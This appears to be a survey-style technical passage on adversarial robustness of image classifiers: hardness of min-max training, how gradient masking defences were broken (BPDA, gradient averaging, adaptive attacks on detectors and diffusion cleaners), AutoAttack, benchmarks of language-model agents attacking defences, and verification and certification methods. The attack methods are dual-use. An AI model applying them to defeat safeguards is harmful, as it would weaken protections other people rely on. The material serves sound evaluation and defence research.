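Even with better gradients and objectives, there might be no efficient method for solving min-max problems of this kind. Complexity theorists study whether one exists for a general smooth function f(θ, δ), where one player chooses θ to lower f and the other chooses δ to raise it.

Finding the best θ overall is intractable in general, even when f does not depend on δ, because the problem is then ordinary minimisation of a function that may have many local minima. Theorists therefore look for a local solution, a pair (θ, δ) at which neither player can gain more than some tolerance τ by a small move. One version, the approximate stationary point, requires only that neither player can make a worthwhile improvement within the allowed range, judging by the slope of f at that point.

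For minimisation alone, gradient descent finds a point where the gradient's norm is at most τ using about 1/τ² gradients. Each step lowers the function, so the search can't go in circles. In robust training, the search can circle because the attacker adjusts δ to raise the same loss that the trainer adjusts θ to lower. For example, if the loss is θδ and both values start positive, the trainer lowers θ until it is negative. The attacker then lowers δ until it is negative too, and the trainer starts raising θ again. They keep circling (0, 0) without settling there.

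*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) explains the difference by how the function's value changes as the two players move. When both minimise, the value falls along every path of improving moves, so it can be used to tell how far along the path they are. It is of little use for this when one player minimises and the other maximises, because it then both rises and falls along the path.

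They proved that finding a local solution is PPAD-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. The problem that defines PPAD is about following a line:

1. There is a directed graph with 2ⁿ points, far too many to list. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out.
2. Two short programs take any point and return the next point and the previous one.
3. One point is known to be the start of a line. The task is to find the end of that line, or an end of any other.

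A line in a finite graph must end somewhere, so another end must exist. But following the arrows to it may take an exponential number of steps, and nobody knows a method that is always fast. PPAD contains every problem that can be efficiently converted into this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium, in which no player of a game gains by changing strategy alone, is also PPAD-hard.

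Daskalakis and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, query complexity (the number of times an algorithm must evaluate f and its gradient) grows exponentially with at least one of the number of variables, the accuracy required, the steepness of f and the curvature of f.

### From coupled to separate constraints

Neither of these 2020 results applied to robust training, because their proofs relied on coupled constraints, where one player's choice limits what the other may do. For example, a rule might require θ and δ to stay within 0.01 of each other. The constraints in robust training are separate, so an attacker's budget of 8/255 stays the same whatever the weights are.

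Most of the hardness comes from the coupling between the players' constraints. In *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) proved PPAD-hardness even for a function that is quadratic in one player's variables and linear in the other's. When the constraints are separate, known algorithms find local solutions of such problems efficiently.

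In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled the case of separate constraints in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proving that it is also PPAD-hard. Earlier proofs had forced δ to stay close to θ, which fails without coupling because when one player gains by copying the other, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead built a function from two hard problems. A local solution that satisfies every gate of a logical circuit solves the first problem. A local solution can break a gate only where the two players' variables nearly coincide, and there it solves the second.

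However, PPAD-hardness rules out fast algorithms only if PPAD problems are hard, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (May 2026) avoided this assumption for algorithms that learn about f only through its values and gradients. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, they proved that any such algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of queries exponential in the number of variables, even when the tolerance τ shrinks only polynomially as variables are added. The bound holds even if the algorithm can do unlimited computation between queries.

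### What worst-case hardness does not show

The theorems show that no method of this kind is fast on every smooth function. The functions in the proofs are built so that their solutions are hard to find, and there is no evidence that the loss of an image classifier resembles them. A worst-case result also doesn't show that a problem is hard in practice. In ordinary training, finding the best weights is intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent routinely finds good ones.

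A stationary point may also be a poor solution for the defender. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example of the loss (θ − δ)², where the defender chooses θ and the attacker chooses δ, both between 0 and 1. One player can always do better by changing its number. A defender who has to choose first should still pick θ = 0.5, which limits the loss to 0.25. The attacker then picks 0 or 1, and the defender could lower the loss by moving towards that number, so the pair is not stationary. The pair θ = δ = 0.3 is stationary because both slopes are zero, but the attacker can raise the loss to 0.49 by switching to δ = 1. An efficient method for finding stationary points therefore might not produce robust networks, and the lack of one doesn't prove that robust networks are hard to find.

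This makes the 2026 theorems weaker evidence about adversarial training than their titles suggest. It doesn't prove that the defender's problem is easy. Even checking the robustness of a network with fixed weights is NP-hard, as noted earlier.

### Where training provably converges

In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved that for very wide networks, adversarial training brings the loss on attacked training examples close to the lowest worst-case loss achievable with weights near the starting point. They also showed that this lowest loss is close to zero for suitable two-layer networks.

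The proof works because the wider a network is, the less each weight has to move during training. In a very wide network, the weights stay so close to their random starting values that the output is almost a linear function of them. The loss is then almost convex in the weights, though it may still have many peaks as a function of the attacker's change. A standard result for convex losses shows that updating the weights against each attack in turn does nearly as well, on average, as the best fixed weights would have done against the same attacks. Single steps may raise the worst-case loss, as in the example with a and b, as long as the average falls.

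The result for two-layer networks required a width exponential in the number of input values, which is impractical for images. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to a polynomial width for two-layer ReLU networks, assuming the training examples are far enough apart. But practical networks are much deeper and narrower, and their weights usually move too far during training for the linear approximation to hold.

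Another approach is to assume that the attacker's problem is easier to solve. In *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization*, Khanduri, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2025) require it to be strongly convex when written as a minimisation, so it has exactly one solution, with no ties. Their algorithm then provably gets close to a stationary point in a limited number of steps. It was competitive with popular methods in adversarial training experiments, although the attack on a deep network does not meet the strong convexity assumption.

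The guarantee for wide networks covers only the attack used in training, so a network trained on one-step attacks could satisfy it and still fail against PGD. It also covers only the training images. Yang and colleagues came close to solving the min-max problem on the CIFAR-10 training images, but a better solution would not necessarily have made their network more robust on new images.

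## How can one tell whether a defence works?

One successful attack shows that a network is not robust on an image, but a failed attack may only mean that the search went wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that slowing the search does not make a defence more robust, even if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

A convincing test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is finished and with full knowledge of how it works. Most defences that seemed to work have failed this test.

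### Gradient masking

PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless while leaving the adversarial examples where they were. This is gradient masking. Saturated outputs can cause it, as when very large logits make the computed gradient round to zero. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which the design of a defence can mask gradients:

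- The defence includes a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding.
- The defence makes random choices each time it runs, so a gradient computed on one run may be wrong for the next.
- The defence passes the image through a very long chain of computations, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or explodes on the way back.

A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Both 0.62 and 0.63 become 0.6, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. The network is still vulnerable, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise 0.62 to 0.651, which rounds to 0.7. The classifier's input then changes by 0.1, about three times as much as the attacker changed the pixel.

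### Replacing the blocked gradient

Athalye and colleagues get past such steps with a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If g is the blocked step and f the rest of the network, the attacker computes f(g(x)) as usual, but on the way back replaces g with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding barely changes the image, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged, with a slope of 1:

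gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, computed at the point g(x)

In the rounding example, the attacker now learns that the classifier would respond to a higher value. Four PGD steps of 2/255 raise the value from 0.62 to 0.651. The first three steps do not change the output, but the approximate gradient keeps pointing the same way until the value crosses 0.65.

One of the defences they broke this way, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The defended network was vulnerable to this stronger attack because it had been trained against a weak one.

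Random defences require a different attack, which averages the gradient over many runs. Attackers use the same method, called expectation over transformations, for objects in front of a camera. One defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture. Its designers had judged an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. Averaging the gradient reduced accuracy to 0%.

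Several signs suggest that a defence is masking gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone broke it. Images transferred from another network had reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had reduced it only to 80%. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences mask gradients without showing any of the five signs, and that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the list as a sufficient test.

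### The record of broken defences

Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The robustness claims for the other two, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

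Testing then improved. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested against an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen of the newer defences, almost all of which had passed such a test, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline network.

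Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. The defences' creators had often tested them with an attack that broke some earlier defence, without considering what the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for all defences. However, they did not choose them for being easy to break. The creators of twelve of the defences accepted that the attack worked, and those of the other did not reply.

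### Taking one defence apart

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, is designed to mask gradients. It replaces ReLU with a rule that passes on the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and a layer computes (0.50, 0.49, 0.10), it passes on (0.50, 0, 0). If a small change to the image raises the second value by 0.02, the layer passes on (0, 0.51, 0) instead, and the next layer receives a very different input.

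The defence's creators reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for a small network that combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues noticed several weaknesses in the evaluation before running anything. The gradient attacks used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. The only black-box attacks relied on transfer from a separately trained copy, and transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

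Their attack took shape in three stages:

1. They ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down without rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck.
2. They plotted how the gap between the correct logit and its nearest rival changed along a random direction. It stayed roughly constant, then jumped, then stayed constant again, all within changes of 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient described only the current flat stretch and gave no hint of the jumps.
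3. They estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random changes with a standard deviation of 8/255 at each step. The jumps averaged out, and the search had a direction to follow.

A hundred of these steps brought accuracy down to 0.16%. The attack takes about two million evaluations per image, but a white-box attacker has no query limit. Plain adversarial training leaves a network of this size with over 40% accuracy, so the defence had removed nearly all the benefit of that training, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack, as with thermometer encoding.

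### Detecting adversarial examples

A defender might try only to reject altered images instead of classifying them correctly. One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested was a second network trained to tell altered images from clean ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about it.

To evade it, they merged the two networks into one classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". They set the extra class's logit so that it was the highest exactly when the detector would reject the image:

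extra logit = (detector's score + 1) × highest ordinary logit

The merged classifier combines the digit classifier with the detector, whose positive score means "altered". An ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack that makes the merged classifier output one of the ten digits fools both networks at once. It succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 length of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak detectors doesn't help much either.

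Many detectors fail because they look for a quirk of existing attacks. Another of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift too much. PGD's images stand out because the network gives the wrong class abnormally high confidence, and minimally altered images because they lie so close to the boundary that noise pushes them back over it. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both signs by picking a clean image from another class and altering the input until its logits matched that image's. The detector had a reported detection rate of 71.4%, but it caught at most 17% of these images, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

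Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason for doubt. Suppose a detector is robust on an image x up to a distance ε. This means that it labels x correctly and that, for every altered version within ε, it either gives the right label or rejects the image. Anyone can turn it into a classifier that never rejects:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
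2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

If an attacker changes x by at most ε/2, the search in step 2 always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of the altered image and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector labels it correctly. The new classifier is therefore robust on x up to ε/2.

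A claim about a detector can be turned into a claim about a classifier, which is easier to judge. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of at least 75% against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. If that were true, there would be a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes half that size, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr found that 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough.

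The search in step 2 is not feasible for a deep network, so the theorem allows a practical detector to exist where no practical classifier does. Tramèr replies that computing power doesn't seem to be what limits robust classifiers, since adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and falls short only on new ones. This argument is reasonable but not a proof, so the reduction is best used to check whether a detector's claims are plausible. Later attacks did break several of the detectors it had cast doubt on.

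### Cleaning the input

Other defences try to remove the attacker's change before the image reaches the classifier. The best known use diffusion models, image generators trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, from 2022, adds enough random noise to drown out the attacker's change, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

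This design combines two of the causes of gradient masking, because it is random and its cleaning can take hundreds of steps, each of which runs a large network. An attacker has to compute gradients through all the steps and average over many runs. The original evaluation of DiffPure used a method that needs less computation but only approximates the gradient, and *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) cites experiments in which that method overestimated robustness.

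DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 has fallen with each better test. It was 71.29% in the original paper and 51.13% under a stronger attack from 2023. *ADBM* (2024) then computed the full gradients, averaged over more runs and took more steps, which reduced accuracy to 45.83%. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a diffusion-based defence on 64 images that the defence had classified correctly, and found a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%, or nine images. The attack may not have caused all of that drop, because the defence's random cleaning sometimes causes errors by itself. The test took two days on two A100 processors, which helps explain why such tests are rare and small.

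*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of research on robustness testing, reports a more negative finding from 2025. Kassis and colleagues found that the robustness of diffusion cleaning collapses when it is tested with correct gradients and enough random samples, even if the defender takes a majority vote over several cleaned copies. A second group independently reached the same conclusion.

New cleaners keep appearing, and their tests still involve compromises. *NADD* (2026) averages gradients over 20 runs but uses the approximate method where computing full gradients is impractical. *TARO* (2026) deals with cleaners that run an optimisation on each image. A true white-box attack on such a cleaner must account for how the cleaner's own gradient changes with the image, rather than treat that gradient as a constant. Given DiffPure's history, it seems wise to treat the reported accuracy of any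 new cleaner as provisional.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill, and defenders have little incentive to break their own work. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which runs the same way on every network with no settings to adjust. It has four parts:

- an untargeted search on cross-entropy, using their version of PGD with automatic step sizes
- the same search on the targeted difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores
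- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the correct class and each of nine others, treating the boundary as locally flat
- Square Attack, the random search described earlier, with 5,000 queries

Each gradient search takes 100 steps. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, they measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

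The table shows why one attack is not enough. It gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under each part, with a budget of about 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | Logits ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
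| Modified training loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same result. On k-winners-take-all, FAB fails on every image, and the attack that doesn't use gradients does best. The third network has no robustness, but someone who ran only the cross-entropy search would have measured an accuracy of 89%.

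Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. The RobustBench leaderboard relies on it and therefore restricts which defences it accepts. A network must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same output every time for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues explain that these rules keep out defences that make standard attacks fail without being more robust. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and promise to lift them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded types. For now, the rules exclude diffusion cleaners that add random noise.

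### Where the standard test still overestimates

RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has found for each network, and some entries fall well below their AutoAttack score:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | What lowered the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | Replacing the gradient of a blocked step (BPDA) |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Transfer from the network it was built on |
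| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack and one more gradient search |

MeanSparse is a component added to networks that have already been through adversarial training. The network used here scores 73.71% without it. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to add 1.6 points of robustness, but under the better attack the network does slightly worse with it than without it. The Neural ODE, a component that computes its output by solving a differential equation, appeared to add nearly five points to a network that scores 66.56% alone, but the transferred images showed that it lowered the score by about two points.

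For 93 of the 98 defended networks on the list, the two figures differ by at most 0.13 points. The five exceptions all have an unusual component or combine two networks. AutoAttack therefore seems dependable for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but much less so for defences that change how the network computes its answer. Many of the 93 close matches may exist only because nobody has designed an attack for those networks. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, and a 2025 finding that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings.

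Thorough testing is also slow. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to test one large ImageNet network on 1,000 images. The paper proposes a much faster score that needs no attack. It measures how well the pattern of a network's input gradient matches the visible structure of the picture, using one gradient for each of a few images. The score put pairs of models in the same order as attack-based tests about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be good enough to choose which models to test thoroughly. But the score can't replace an attack, because it depends on the gradient, which many failed defences distorted.

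### Can AI agents do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on language models could devise these attacks. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images within the budget. It breaks the defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what it was on the original images.

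The benchmark has 51 defences in their original, often messy research code, and 24 that a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The best figures reported for a single model, Claude Opus 4, were 30% and 79%. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke almost as many of the simplified defences (75%) but only 13% of the real ones.

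An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows where agents got stuck. The best agent on real code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form. It obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13, and completed a full attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary software trouble, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. The rest was gradient masking. In one case the agent got around a blocked step with a substitute gradient that just returned the sum of the pixels, which is useless for an attack.

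The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Some of the defences had already been broken in published papers that the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper barely helped it.

These scores come from 2025 models and probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, though the agents did much worse when they could not build on those methods. Agents attacking image defences can draw on a similarly large library of past attacks.

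## Can robustness be proved, and for how large a network?

When every attack on an image fails, a better attack may still succeed. To rule this out, a defender has to solve the attacker's problem exactly, or at least find a limit that no attack can pass. Programs called verifiers attempt this. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, states their task in terms of margins. For each wrong class j, the verifier looks for

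mⱼ = the smallest value of z_y(x + δ) − zⱼ(x + δ) over all δ in Δ

where z stands for the logits and y for the correct class. If every mⱼ is positive, the network answers y under every allowed change. This is the inner maximisation again, with a margin in place of cross-entropy and the sign reversed.

An attack gives only an upper bound on mⱼ, but a proof needs a lower bound. Given enough time, a complete verifier always produces either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is faster, but it only computes a lower bound on mⱼ and returns "unknown" if that bound is not positive.

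### Why exact verification is slow

Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. If each unit's state were fixed, the network would be a linear function and the smallest margin would be easy to find, but a change to the image can switch units on or off.

The verifier therefore works out the range of inputs that each unit could receive within the budget. A unit whose input stays between −3 and −1 is always off, and one whose input stays between 0.2 and 0.9 is always on. A unit whose input could range from −1 to 2 is unstable, and the verifier must consider both cases. With fifty unstable units, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion.

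Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exactly verifying robustness is NP-complete for ReLU networks (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every such network, and most computer scientists think none exists.

The difficulty arises because a ReLU network can encode a logical puzzle. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of test problems that does this. Each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A condition such as "a or b or not c" can become

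1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

which equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Further units check that every input really is 0 or 1. A verifier that can tell whether all the conditions can reach 1 together has decided whether the puzzle has a solution, and that is the best-known NP-complete problem.

### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers avoid trying most of the combinations. They usually work like this:

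1. Compute a quick lower limit on the margin. If it is positive, the network is robust on this image.
2. Run an attack. If it finds a wrong answer, the network is not robust.
3. Otherwise pick an unstable unit and split the problem in two, with the unit on in one half and off in the other.
4. Treat each half in the same way, and discard any part whose lower limit is positive.

The proof is complete when no parts remain to be checked. Each split removes one source of uncertainty, so the limits tend to tighten. A few splits may be enough if the limits start out tight, but the number of parts can grow exponentially if they start out loose.

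### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is the least computationally demanding way to get a limit. It works through the network layer by layer, calculating a lowest and a highest possible value for every number. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it multiplies the positive weights by the lowest inputs and the negative weights by the highest. At a ReLU unit, it applies the function to both ends of the range.

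These limits are always valid but often loose, because they treat numbers that depend on each other as if they were independent. A network with two units can compute the absolute value of x:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x lies between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the sum between 0 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1. A sum of 2 would need x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

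Splitting on the sign of x removes the error. If x is at least 0, the second unit is off and the sum is x, which lies between 0 and 1. If x is negative, the sum is −x, which also lies between 0 and 1. In a deep network such errors grow from layer to layer, and splitting on every unstable unit would take too much computation.

### Linear bounds

A better method limits each unit's output by straight lines instead of constants. If a unit's input z can range from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive, then

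αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper lines for the two units are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and the limit is exactly 1. The lower lines are αx and −αx if both units use the same slope, and they add up to 0. The linear bounds therefore recover the true range without a split.

The lower limit depends on the slopes. With a slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, it would be x, which can be as low as −1. The α-CROWN method therefore adjusts the slopes to make the final limit as high as possible. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps for each layer. The verifier computes the range of every unit's input, replaces each ReLU with a line, and substitutes backwards through the earlier layers until it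 has a linear function of the image. The earlier formula for a linear model's worst-case margin then gives the lowest value of that function within an ℓ∞ budget. If this value is positive, the proof is complete.

According to Chiu and colleagues, methods of this kind can handle networks with millions of neurons.

### What single-unit bounds miss

Some looseness remains however well the verifier chooses its lines. Consider two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the sum

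ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

| Method | Upper limit on the sum |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 |
| Best lines for each unit separately | 3 |
| True maximum | 2 |

Each unit's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper line is (z + 2)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both units receive 1 and output 1, but the line allows each of them 1.5. No better line exists, because this one touches the ReLU function at both ends of the range. A tighter limit must account for how the two units' inputs are related. The verifier has to split on both units to lower the limit, which is still 3 after one split.

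In 2019, Salman and colleagues called this limit a "convex relaxation barrier". Computing the best possible bounds of this type took a great deal of computing time, but they were not much better than the quick ones, so a large gap remained between what attacks could break and what verifiers could prove.

Verifiers can get past the barrier with constraints that link several units, or with semidefinite programming, a more powerful kind of optimisation. But Chiu and colleagues report that semidefinite methods need too much computation for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

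Interval ranges also suit ℓ∞ budgets better than ℓ2 budgets. The changes allowed under an ℓ2 budget form a ball. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around that ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Chiu and colleagues combined a restricted form of semidefinite programming with linear bounds to follow the ball's shape more closely. On five networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, this increased the share of images proved robust by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over earlier methods.

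### Training a network to be provable

A robust network can still be almost impossible to verify. At each of two ℓ∞ budgets, De Palma compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same seven-layer design and gave the verifier up to ten minutes per image.

| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy (first 500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
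| 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The 0.0% means that the verifier could not prove any image safe in the time allowed, not that the adversarially trained network has no robustness. AutoAttack failed on 41.62% of the images.

Certified training, used for the other two networks, uses the verifier's bounds during training. In its original form, it computes a lower bound on each margin and minimizes the loss the network would have if its margins were that small. This loss is at least as high as the worst-case loss, so a low value guarantees that the worst-case loss is also low, which a low loss under PGD does not.

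Surprisingly, networks trained with the loosest bounds, plain intervals, have often done better than those trained with tighter ones. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best interval-trained network in De Palma's comparison has a certified accuracy of 34.97%, compared with 32.59% for CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds. De Palma attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of interval bounds. Gradient descent works best when the loss changes gradually with the weights, but some linear methods switch a slope from 0 to 1 as a unit's range shifts, which makes the bound jump. Training can also compensate for loose bounds by finding weights for which they are tight.

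This is not a general rule. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes, the order is reversed, with 22.14% for CROWN-IBP and 19.82% for intervals. Tighter limits may still give better results if researchers can make them easier to optimise.

Training on interval limits alone greatly reduces clean accuracy, so newer methods combine them with an attack. In the method De Palma builds on, the loss uses a weighted average of the margin under attack and the interval limit, with the interval limit weighted at 1% for a budget of 2/255 and 50% for 8/255. A full branch-and-bound verifier then checks the finished network. At 2/255, even the 1% weight turns a network that is hard to verify into one that a verifier can prove robust on nearly two thirds of images.

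De Palma also trained the certified network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained one. At 2/255 this raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255 clean accuracy rose by a percentage point, but certified accuracy hardly changed.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

Some networks have a guarantee built into their design and need no separate verifier. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. When both changes are measured in the ℓ2 norm, a classifier's answer cannot change within a radius of

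(highest logit − second-highest logit) / (√2 × L)

The √2 appears because the smallest change that closes the gap lowers one logit and raises the other by the same amount. If L is 1 and the top logit leads by 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. Computing this takes one forward pass through the network.

Every network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, and the easy way to estimate it is to multiply the constants of its layers. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of about a million, which makes the radius too small to be useful. Designers therefore hold every layer to a constant of 1, for example by using weight matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They also have to train for large margins, since, as Brau and colleagues point out, a network can have a constant of 1 and still give certificates close to zero.

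SortNet, a network of this kind, seems to have the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, trained it with ten million synthetic images and reached 41.78%, up from the previous best of 40.39%, with a clean accuracy of 54.75%. On CIFAR-100, a similar SortNet reached only 17.28%.

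Altstidl and colleagues reached 69.05% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with another design, for ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255 (about 0.14). That limit is less than a third of the 0.5 that RobustBench uses.

Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind language models, has no Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the input by itself. Researchers have built substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

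### Randomised smoothing

The methods so far depend on the inner workings of the network. Randomised smoothing treats it as a black box, so it can handle a network of any size. It replaces a classifier f with a new classifier g that takes a vote:

g(x) = the class that f gives most often to x + noise

The noise is drawn independently for every pixel value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues proved the standard guarantee in 2019. If f gives the top class to the noisy image with probability p, and p is more than ½, then g keeps its answer under every change with an ℓ2 length below

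R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a bell curve's area lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof works by finding the worst possible f. Suppose f is wrong on 1% of the noisy copies of x, and the attacker moves the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the attacker wants as many of them as possible to land where f is wrong. The points that gain the most probability from the move are those furthest along the direction of δ. The worst f is therefore wrong everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and right everywhere else.

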